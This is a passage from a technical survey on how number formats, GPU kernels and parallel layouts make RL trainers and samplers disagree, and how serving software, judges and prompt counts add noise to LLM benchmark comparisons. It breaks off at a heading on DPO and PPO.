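The number format may even reverse an algorithm's effect on the policy. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit is meant to preserve entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entropy collapsed under DAPO in BF16 but rose after a switch to FP16 and a separate fix for the rounding of log-probabilities. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

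Nearly all of these experiments used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. MiniMax-M1 comes closest to preference training, because reward models scored its answers on tasks such as creative writing. However, its developers don't report the effect of the FP32 output layer separately for those tasks. Phantom clipping doesn't depend on the source of the reward, so it should also occur in PPO-based RLHF if the training code clips the ratio between trainer and sampler.

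A precision gap can also distort RLHF's KL penalty, which many of the experiments on checkable tasks left out. In the failing Hugging Face run, FP32 log-probabilities were on average 0.0105 per token lower than BF16 ones. If a program ran the policy in FP32 and the reference model in BF16, a gap of that size would lower the estimated KL divergence of a 400-token answer by 4.2. With β = 0.05, the answer would gain 0.21 in reward. An answer twice as long would gain twice as much, so training would reward longer answers regardless of whether people preferred them.

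## Kernels and parallel layouts that make trainer and sampler disagree

The trainer and the sampler can give the same token different probabilities even when both hold the same weights in the same number format. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the sampler (vLLM) and 0 in the trainer (PyTorch's FSDP). Most gaps are far smaller. Some gaps come from bugs, but they also occur between two correct programs, mainly because the programs add the same numbers in a different order.

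### The order of addition

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order can change the result. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, a post by Google engineers, illustrate this with BF16 numbers near 2. The next BF16 value after 2 is 2.015625, and 0.0078125 is exactly half of that gap. An exact tie rounds to the neighbour whose last bit is zero, which here is 2. With three numbers, the two possible groupings give:

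(2 + 0.0078125) + 0.0078125 = 2 + 0.0078125 = 2

2 + (0.0078125 + 0.0078125) = 2 + 0.015625 = 2.015625

Each output of a matrix multiplication in a language model is a sum of thousands of products, and a GPU divides the work among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The unpredictable order in which cores finish therefore can't fully explain why results vary, though people often blame it.

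The number of rows in the batch changes the result. A small batch leaves many of the GPU's cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then add the parts, a technique known as split-K. With a large batch, it may compute each sum in one piece. A server batches whatever requests arrive together, so the additions for the same prompt can be grouped differently at different times.

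Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always picking the most likely token. There were 80 distinct answers among the 1,000. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

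The trainer and the sampler almost never process batches of the same shape. The sampler generates one token at a time for a changing set of prompts, while the trainer processes whole answers at once. Fusion adds another difference, since a fused kernel can keep an intermediate result in FP32 where two separate kernels would round it to BF16.

Sometimes the trainer and sampler use different algorithms. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026), a post from the team behind the training library SkyRL, describes this for models with linear attention, a replacement for ordinary attention that takes less compute. Training software computes linear attention in chunks, while generation software computes it token by token. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but individual values in a layer's output differed by as much as 0.25.

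### Splitting a layer over several GPUs

Tensor parallelism divides a layer's weight matrices among GPUs. Suppose an output is the sum of 4,000 products. With two GPUs, each adds 2,000 products, and they then combine their partial sums. With four, each adds 1,000, and the different grouping changes the rounding.

Only some ways of dividing the work have this effect. The table draws on Jiang's post and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tencent and several Chinese universities.

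| Type of parallelism | What each GPU handles | Does it regroup sums in the forward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | some of the examples | only by changing the batch size |
| Pipeline | some of the layers | no |
| Tensor, split by columns | some of a layer's outputs | no |
| Tensor, split by rows | part of the sum for every output | yes |
| Expert | some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer | yes |
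| Context | part of a long text | yes |

Using the same layout for the trainer and sampler would avoid this problem but waste hardware. The trainer needs memory for gradients and the optimizer, while the sampler needs it for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues followed the common practice of using different layouts. Their sampler used a tensor-parallel size of 4, while their trainer used sizes of 2 for tensor, 2 for context and 8 for expert parallelism.

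Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier attempts to match the trainer and sampler largely overlooked tensor parallelism. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, they describe kernels that arrange all the additions in one fixed tree. Each GPU computes a branch of the tree, so the result is the same for every tensor-parallel size.

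### A token that goes to a different expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router scores the experts in a layer, and only the highest-scoring ones process the token. Rounding errors usually change a layer's output slightly, but here they can change which weights the model uses. Suppose a layer uses the top eight experts, and the eighth and ninth score 0.5002 and 0.5001. An error of 0.0002 can swap them. Later layers then receive a noticeably different input, which may also change their choices of experts.

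Even rare differences in expert choice can affect many tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used in several of the experiments below, has 48 layers. If the trainer and sampler chose different experts for 1% of tokens in each layer, independently across layers, about 38% of tokens would go to different experts in at least one layer.

### From rounding error to off-policy training

Training is on-policy if the answers come from exactly the policy that the trainer updates. When the sampler's probabilities q differ from the trainer's probabilities p, training is slightly off-policy, even if the trainer sends its new weights to the sampler after every step.

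Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show what this does to a simple policy-gradient update. At any point in an answer, the average update is

E_q[R · s] = E_q[R] · s̄ + Cov_q(R, s)

R is the reward, s is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token, and s̄ is the average of s over the tokens the sampler might produce. The covariance term contains the useful information about which tokens lead to higher rewards. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, is zero when p and q are equal.

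Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and both always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.60 and the sampler gives it 0.62. With respect to the network's score for A, s is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 when the sampler picks A and −0.60 when it picks B. The averages are

under the trainer's probabilities: 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0

under the sampler's probabilities: 0.62 × 0.40 − 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.02

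The update therefore makes A more likely, moving the trainer toward the sampler. If the sampler stayed fixed, the trainer would stop at 0.62. But the sampler receives the trainer's new weights, and if its arithmetic still gives A a higher probability than the trainer's does, its probability for A rises too. Further updates repeat this, so A keeps getting more likely even though it earns no extra reward. SFT on another model's answers avoids this feedback because its target is fixed, even though the two models differ far more than a trainer and a sampler do.

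Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch while training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems. Among tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the median mismatch was 65–96% as large as the median change from one optimizer step. Most of the mismatch had no consistent direction, but a small part did, because the sampler more often picks tokens whose probability it sets too high. This one-sided part was 7–10% of the average mismatch in normal training, but it reached 51% when the run began to collapse. The model's score on AIME 2024 then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. With a sampler that matched the trainer exactly, the model kept improving for all 300 steps.

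### Experiments that isolate the mismatch

Yao and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in August 2025. While training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32 GPUs, they saw a gap between the trainer's and sampler's token probabilities and first suspected vLLM, the sampler. One possible cause was that vLLM didn't return the exact probabilities it had sampled from. They patched this and another suspected fault, but the gap remained. They then reweighted each token to compensate for the gap, which improved training.

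A month later, Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on mathematics in three ways. Without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with importance weights, and also without them when the sampler matched the trainer bit for bit. The last run is the best evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, because it removed the mismatch itself, whereas the importance weights might have helped for another reason.

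*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a study from ByteDance, makes the same comparison in more detail. It uses VeXact, a sampler that shares its model code and kernels with the trainer. The first experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping, with one update per batch. With vLLM as the sampler, Qwen3-30B-A3B began to get worse after step 280, and its AIME 2024 reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also much less stable with vLLM, so this kind of failure can happen without routing errors.

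GRPO also failed with vLLM. The small model's training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it eventually fell to almost zero if the trainer recomputed the old log-probabilities, and to about 0.4 if the trainer used the sampler's. VeXact was also the more stable sampler in repeat experiments with other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

Using the sampler's probabilities may not be enough because the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model. An update that makes a good token more likely in the trainer may not do so in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

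### Making the two programs agree exactly

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they can't adapt to small or uneven batches. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes extending the idea to training, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the PyTorch training library TorchTitan.

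By October 2026, the slowdown had shrunk. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu et al., 2026) reports that vLLM and the trainer agreed on the log-probability of every sampled token from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, while sampling throughput fell by 8.7%.

Shen and colleagues' November post covers asynchronous training, in which the sampler's weights are always somewhat out of date. They distinguish this "weight lag" from kernel mismatch, which fluctuates from token to token. Weight lag changes smoothly, so importance sampling can correct for it without capping the importance weights. Their method, REINFORCE Zero, therefore removes the kernel mismatch and uses ordinary importance sampling for the lag. It trained stably for 20,000 updates and could learn from answers generated 64 weight versions earlier. It also completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training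 with the same aligned kernels.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues achieved exact agreement between trainer and sampler on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Their kernels fix the order of addition within each chip, and every chip then adds the partial sums from the others in the same order. The trainer also reuses the sampler's forward pass, with separate code for the gradients. To locate any remaining errors, they compare the log-probabilities from generating the answer token by token, from running the finished answer through the sampler again, and from the trainer. If the first two differ, the sampler is inconsistent with itself, and if only the trainer's values differ, the mismatch is between the trainer and the sampler.

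In their system Unimatch, Zhu and colleagues divide a layer where possible so that each GPU computes complete outputs and no partial sums need adding. Elsewhere they convert the partial sums to integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order. In the BF16 example, multiplying by 128 turns the three numbers into 256, 1 and 1. Their sum is always 258, which converts back to 2.015625.

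Reports of the cost of exact agreement vary widely:

| | Cost compared with the ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.7% lower sampling throughput |
| Jiang, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25% more time per training step |
| Zhu and colleagues, Unimatch | 2% less to 4% more time per training step |
| Zhu and colleagues, tests of systems with a fixed order | up to 91% lower training throughput |

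These figures describe different models and different parts of the training loop, so they can't be ranked directly. The 91% is a worst case that includes the overhead of turning off forms of parallelism that a system doesn't support. Still, the first and third rows suggest that exact agreement doesn't always add much overhead.

### Correcting for the disagreement

The alternative is to leave both programs unchanged and adjust the update with importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by p/q. In the two-token example, A gets a weight of 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97, and B gets 0.40/0.38, or about 1.05. The average update is then zero, as it should be.

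The ratio can become very large for rare tokens, and a few of them may dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling (TIS), the correction that Yao and colleagues proposed, therefore uses

min( p/q, C )

where C is a fixed cap. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.003, the sampler gives it 0.001, and C is 2. The correct weight is 3, but the token gets only 2, so some of the drift remains.

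The developers of verl, OpenRLHF, SkyRL and other libraries added TIS within 17 days of the first post. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper by the same group, reports that TIS improves ordinary BF16 training and keeps training stable even with a heavily quantized sampler. Quantizing the sampler speeds up generation but makes the mismatch much larger.

In routing replay for mixture-of-experts models, the sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. This prevents the trainer and sampler from using different experts but leaves ordinary rounding errors. The overhead depends on the software. *Relax* reports an overhead of 1.9% in its own system and a 32% slowdown in verl with the same configuration.

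Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, subtracts s̄ from the gradient of every sampled token. In the two-token example, the gradients change from 0.40 and −0.60 to 0.38 and −0.62. Their average under the sampler's probabilities is 0.62 × 0.38 − 0.38 × 0.62 = 0. The correction is the same whichever token the sampler picks, so it avoids the occasional huge weights that importance sampling produces.

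Computing s̄ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, storing these probabilities for a batch of 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. In their tests, this worked as well as the exact version and changed the training time by less than 1%.

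They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems for 800 steps with three quantized samplers. The table gives accuracy on the training problems.

| Sampler | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | similar | similar |
| KV cache also reduced to 4-bit floating point | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer KV cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

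Score centering clearly beat TIS only with the coarsest sampler. It is also weaker on old answers, because it removes the drift but still measures the covariance under the sampler's probabilities, which become a poor guide when the trainer has moved far from the sampler. In a test on a small model whose sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with importance sampling. *EPRO* (2026) describes a later method that instead estimates the sampler's policy from its answers and allows for errors in the estimate.

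### Where the two answers conflict

Marek and Ryabinin call removing the mismatch completely impractical because it would slow the sampler too much. This now looks too pessimistic when the trainer and sampler use the same number format, given the 8.7% that Shen and colleagues reported a month later. The objection is still fair for quantized samplers, because changing the order of addition cannot make a 4-bit sampler match a BF16 trainer, and using 4-bit arithmetic in the trainer as well could harm the gradients.

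Shen and colleagues say that kernel mismatch "persists despite" importance sampling. In one sense it must, because reweighting tokens doesn't change how the trainer or sampler computes their probabilities. Results are mixed on whether the remaining mismatch ruins training. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) kept training stable for Yao and colleagues and in two of Marek and Ryabinin's three 30-billion-parameter tests. But Zhu and colleagues saw a run with TIS collapse within 300 steps, even though both the trainer and sampler used ordinary precision.

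Answer length may explain part of this, because Marek and Ryabinin used short answers and a one-sided error grows with every token. In the ByteDance study, the correction that came closest to the run without mismatch combined TIS with discarding whole answers whose accumulated mismatch was too large. Discarding answers without TIS worked less well. The researchers could choose among such combinations by comparing them with VeXact, but someone without a matched sampler has to guess the thresholds.

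Marek and Ryabinin argue that drift accumulates during training, so a mild mismatch should cause the same collapse as a severe one, only later. They made the mismatch severe to see differences within 800 steps, and treat the results as a proxy for longer training with a milder mismatch. REINFORCE Zero ran for 20,000 updates, 25 times as many. Running score centering for that long on ordinary, mismatched software would better test whether removing drift is enough.

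The two groups also tested different things. REINFORCE Zero relies on importance sampling, and its success shows that importance sampling works well once the kernels agree, but not that score centering would fail if the kernels disagreed.

Nearly everyone behind these results has a product to promote. Shen works at Inferact, a company founded by creators of vLLM, and the other named contributors to the post work at NVIDIA and AMD, which sell the GPUs. Marek and Ryabinin work at Together AI, which sells fast model inference and so benefits if customers can keep a fast, quantized sampler. Google's recipe uses Google's chips and training library, and the 91% figure comes from people presenting a rival to the systems they measured. These interests don't make the results wrong, but an independent comparison of the overhead would be valuable.

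Jiang reports that removing the mismatch with his own system brought no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps, though each step took 25% longer. This is consistent with the collapses of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took more than 200 steps when the sampler wasn't quantized. A short experiment may therefore show the slowdown from exact agreement without running long enough to show the benefit.

### Algorithms that compensate for software

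An algorithm can seem better than its rivals because it compensates for mismatch, as in Qi and colleagues' comparison of number formats. In synchronous training, any gain from TIS or score centering must come from this compensation, because when the trainer and sampler agree, every importance weight is 1 and s̄ is 0, so neither method changes anything. Both methods were introduced as corrections for mismatch.

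Shen and colleagues found that REINFORCE Zero didn't need methods that discard suspicious answers once the trainer and sampler kernels agreed, even with old answers. Part of the apparent value of these methods in asynchronous training may therefore come from mismatched software.

Mismatch may also partly explain why GRPO's practice of subtracting the group's average score is thought to work well. Marek and Ryabinin trained a small model whose sampler had slightly altered weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable when they subtracted the group average. In exact on-policy training, subtracting a constant from all rewards reduces noise but doesn't change the average update. With a mismatch, subtracting the group average also reduces the drift, because drift is proportional to the average reward.

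PPO's clipping seems to be useful in its own right. In Marek and Ryabinin's small-model tests, PPO survived training on old answers but collapsed with a quantized sampler, so clipping helped with the stale data it was designed for but not with numerical error. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by analysing the algorithm. It argues that clipping is much more important to GRPO than importance sampling is, because clipping restrains the updates.

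To find out how much of a method's advantage is compensation, one could run it and a baseline on both matched and mismatched software, with several seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each combination. The amount of compensation is

(method's lead with mismatch) − (method's lead without mismatch)

If a method leads by 10 points on ordinary software but by only 2 when the trainer and sampler use matched kernels, 8 of the 10 points come from compensating for the numerical mismatch between them. In asynchronous training, the sampler's weights also need to lag the trainer's by the same amount in every run. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effects of stale answers with those of numerical error.

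Score centering's lead over TIS grew with the size of the mismatch, from no clear lead with the mildest quantization to 1 point with the next and 18 points with the coarsest. This is further evidence that score centering helps by reducing the harm from the mismatch, because a method that made learning better in general should keep some of its lead when the mismatch is small.

The same test would be useful for PPO-based RLHF, since nearly all of these experiments used mathematics problems. Marek and Ryabinin point out that subtracting the exact expected reward at each point in an answer would cancel the drift on average. PPO's value model estimates this quantity, whereas GRPO uses one average for the whole answer. PPO with a good value model might therefore tolerate mismatched software better than GRPO, and a researcher comparing the two on such software would count that tolerance as an advantage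 of PPO itself.

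## How hardware and software change benchmark scores

Software can also create a gap between two methods after training. One program generates the model's benchmark answers and another grades them, and the settings of either can change the score even though the model's weights stay the same. The generating program is often vLLM, which also generates samples during reinforcement learning, so the rounding errors that disturb training affect benchmark answers too.

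### Twelve setups for one model

Many researchers evaluate models with greedy decoding, which should give the same answers every time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with four models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran each model in vLLM on 12 setups, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

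| | AIME 2024: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH-500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two R1-Distill models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The 9.2 in the first row is about what you would get if a coin toss decided whether each of the 30 answers was correct.

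Because the setups add numbers in different orders, rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In one example, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the AIME answers first diverged after about 46 tokens on average. In FP32, all 12 setups gave identical AIME answers.

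Knowing the hardware doesn't let anyone correct a benchmark score for its effects. On L40S GPUs in BF16, the same model's AIME accuracy varied more across batch sizes with four GPUs (a standard deviation of 13.5 points) than with two (3.3). In FP16, it varied less with four GPUs (5.1) than with two (10.7). Yuan and colleagues found clearer patterns in token probabilities, which varied less with larger batches, but whether a small change in probability changes an answer is largely chance.

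The LayerCast paper recommends FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Because FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, the paper also proposes LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as consistent.

### Seeds, clusters and evaluation frameworks

The alternative is to sample answers at random and average over several runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this with nine reasoning models and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds on small mathematics tests. The larger figures are probably gaps between the highest and lowest scores, because a test with 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation much above 9 points. Averaging over ten seeds made the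 scores far steadier, and they consider ten the minimum for tests as small as AIME.

They also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different GPUs. Even after averaging over seeds, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-weight model and 6 points for a 7-billion-weight one. These gaps are weaker evidence of a hardware effect than they seem. If they used ten seeds per cluster, as they usually did for this test, each average would have a standard error of about 2 points, and chance alone would typically put the best and worst of the five averages 4 or 5 points apart. Only the 8-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

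Changing the hardware seems to act much like changing the seed. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled answers per AIME problem, the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups in BF16, compared with 0.4 points when they averaged 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of this model. Averaging would reduce that to 1.6 points with 16 runs and 0.8 with 64. Changing the hardware therefore added little or nothing to the variation between seeds, and averaging reduced both.

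Differences between evaluation frameworks are less likely to average out, because frameworks use different prompt templates and extract the final answer differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, with everything else fixed. One model scored 26.6 on AIME 2024 with both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2 with lighteval and 17.7 with evalchemy. They describe framework effects as generally 1 to 2 points, and this larger gap could be partly noise because they used only three seeds.

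They then retested published models under one standard setup. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics tests after training small models with reinforcement learning. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for the model they started from, so the reported gains apparently came from the evaluation. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0 and also improved on the other tests. All these models learned from checkable answers rather than preferences, so the retest is only indirect evidence about preference training.

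### Restarts, request order and the compile cache

*Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) investigates where the variation arises inside vLLM. Ronan first sent the same questions twice to one running server, using greedy decoding and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only 32.0% of the answers matched exactly, although the grade (right or wrong) was the same for 91.7%.

Ronan then tested a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,244 questions on four recent NVIDIA GPUs. Among other things, he varied the compile cache, where vLLM keeps GPU code compiled on earlier runs.

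| What changed between two runs | Grades that flipped |
|---|---|
| Restart only, on three of the GPUs | 0–0.013% |
| Restart only, on a consumer RTX 5080 | 2.7% |
| Order of the requests | 3.7–4.6% |
| Compile cache emptied | up to 4.7% |
| Type of GPU | 3.8–5.0% |
| New server, handling 96 requests at once | 4.7–6.1% |

Most of the variation in the last row comes from the changing batches on a busy server. The same server gave identical answers when it handled one request at a time.

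The first row can mislead careful researchers. Someone who repeats an evaluation on one machine, in the same order, may see no variation and conclude that the score is exact, although switching to another GPU would change about one grade in 20 or 25. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which fixes the order of addition, three of the four GPUs gave identical answers. The fourth, a GB300, still gave answers that depended on its compile cache and matched none of the others.

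Flips in opposite directions partly cancel. If a share f of n grades flips, equally often each way, the score changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of

√( f / n )

If 5% of grades flip at random, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the standard deviation of the change in score is 0.5 points for Ronan's 2,244 questions, 0.8 points for a test with 805 prompts and 4.1 points for the 30 problems of AIME.

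The grader can be random too. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions. Ronan found that a widely used program for grading it fills in missing details of some instructions at random, so the same answer can be graded against different requirements on different runs.

A server's earlier requests can also affect its answers, because many servers use prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that prefix caching changes whether individual answers are correct, even where the total score does not detectably change. It recommends that researchers report the serving program, its version, the weight format and the cache settings, which few do now.

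### Judges, library versions and answer length

The usual benchmarks for preference-trained models add another source of variation, because a second language model grades the answers. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Arena-Hard uses the same judge on 500 harder prompts, with answers from an older GPT-4 as the baseline.

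Changing the judge can shift every score. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports results under two judges on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions graded from 1 to 10. Scores were 0.9 to 1.7 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo. The order of the methods also changed in places. With Llama 3 Instruct, DPO scored 7.0 and the untuned starting model 6.9 under GPT-4 Turbo, but under GPT-4 DPO scored 8.0 and the starting model 8.1. The general shift between the judges is not noise, but differences as small as 0.1 may well be, as the paper acknowledges.

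Judges also tend to prefer long answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The choice between the two rates can decide which method looks better. The table compares DPO with CPO, a relative that has no reference model and adds an SFT loss, on Mistral 7B Instruct:

| | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
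| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 24.9 | 28.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 22.6 |

CPO ranks above SimPO on Arena-Hard but below it on AlpacaEval 2, although the models and the judge are the same. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and they suspect that Arena-Hard, which had no length penalty, favours longer answers.

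Decoding settings vary too. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 for one group of models, 0.7 for another and 0.9 for the Llama 3 models. They chose 0.9 by trying five temperatures with a DPO model and then used it for all methods, which is fair to DPO. But a later researcher who tests a new method at 0.7 and copies the DPO score from their table is comparing temperatures as well as methods. On mathematics tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.

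Researchers who report AlpacaEval scores may have run different tests. According to a copy of the AlpacaEval manual on Ecosyste.ms, version 2 replaced both the default judge and the baseline answers. The length-controlled win rate later became the default score because it correlates better with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes (0.98 instead of 0.93). Smaller updates can also matter. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp* notes that reproducing SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 results requires version 0.6.2 of the evaluation library, because the library has changed. Nobody seems to have published scores for the same models under both versions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

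### What 805 prompts can show

Even with a perfect judge and no rounding errors, a score depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. Suppose a model wins 40% of the comparisons in AlpacaEval 2. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the win rate is

√( p · (1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.4 × 0.6 / 805 ) = 0.017

or 1.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±3.4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error √2 times as large, 2.4 points, and a margin of ±4.8.

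This treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts. In fact they answer the same ones, and a prompt that suits one model often suits the other. If ρ is the correlation between their results on the same prompt, the standard error of the difference is

√( 2 · p · (1 − p) · (1 − ρ) / n )

| Correlation ρ | Prompts that only one of the models wins | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
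|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 2.4 | ±4.8 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 2.0 | ±4.0 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.7 | ±3.4 |
| 0.7 | 14% | 1.3 | ±2.6 |

Pairing the prompts in this way takes no extra resources, but it requires the result for each prompt, and most papers report only totals. The figures are approximate for AlpacaEval 2 because the judge's preference can be a fraction and the length-controlled win rate involves a further estimate.

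Many published gaps between variants of DPO are smaller than these margins. With Llama 3 Instruct, Meng and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 40.3 for DPO, 41.1 for R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, and 44.7 for SimPO. R-DPO's lead of 0.8 points over DPO would be within the margin at any correlation in the table. SimPO's lead of 4.4 points would exceed the margin at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0. On Arena-Hard, which has fewer prompts, SimPO leads DPO by 1.2 points, with an unpaired standard error of about 3.

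More recent gaps between methods are no larger. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0* lists January 2026 results for GANPO, an addition to existing preference methods. With Llama 3 Instruct, GANPO raised the length-controlled rate by 1.5 points over DPO and 2.2 points over SimPO. But the DPO model in that list scored 32.3, which is 8 points below Meng's DPO model, also trained from Llama 3 Instruct. That difference is much larger than GANPO's gains, although the evaluation can't explain all of it because the training also differed.

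Agreement across several experiments is stronger evidence than a gap in one. SimPO beat DPO on the length-controlled rate in all four of Meng's settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The average lead is 5.0 points. If the four differences are independent, its standard error is about 1.1 even without pairing, so the choice of prompts can't plausibly explain the lead. However, this calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs or a fault that all four settings share.

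### Random variation and fixed bias

Averaging an evaluation over K runs divides the error from random variation between runs by √K. If 5% of grades flip between runs on 805 prompts, ten runs reduce this error from 0.8 points to about 0.25. Repeated runs don't reduce the 1.7 points of error from the choice of prompts, because every run uses the same ones. Reducing that error would require more prompts.

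Adding more runs or prompts does not remove a fixed bias. If the evaluation program puts two BOS tokens at the start of each prompt, or an updated library computes the win rate differently, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Rounding error on a single machine can look like a fixed bias because it may repeat exactly from run to run. Changing the request order or the GPU makes the error vary, so one can measure and average it.

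A bias distorts a comparison between two models only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. This can happen when the bias depends on something the alignment method changes, most obviously the length of the answers. In Ronan's first study, the limit on answer length cut off a fifth to a quarter of the answers. If one method produces longer answers than another, such a limit lowers its score more, and repeating the test does not correct this. A judge that prefers long answers has the opposite effect.

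*Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, shows how to guard against both problems. The study used the same prompt, scoring rule and length limit for every model and flagged any run in which the limit cut off more than 5% of answers. It paired the methods by training seed. Its criterion for an effect, set before training, was that the difference between the methods exceed twice the standard deviation between seeds on a 300-problem test and favour the same method on 200 harder problems. Because both tests share a prompt and a scoring rule, a fault in the prompt or the rule could still favour the same method on both.

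## Comparisons of alignment methods in a single codebase

Even with careful evaluation, researchers can't fairly compare two alignment methods if they used different training software for each. Several groups have therefore run many methods in one codebase, with the same models, data and tests. Any remaining difference in results should come from the methods themselves, how well the researchers tuned each one, or chance.

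### DPO and PPO in 2024

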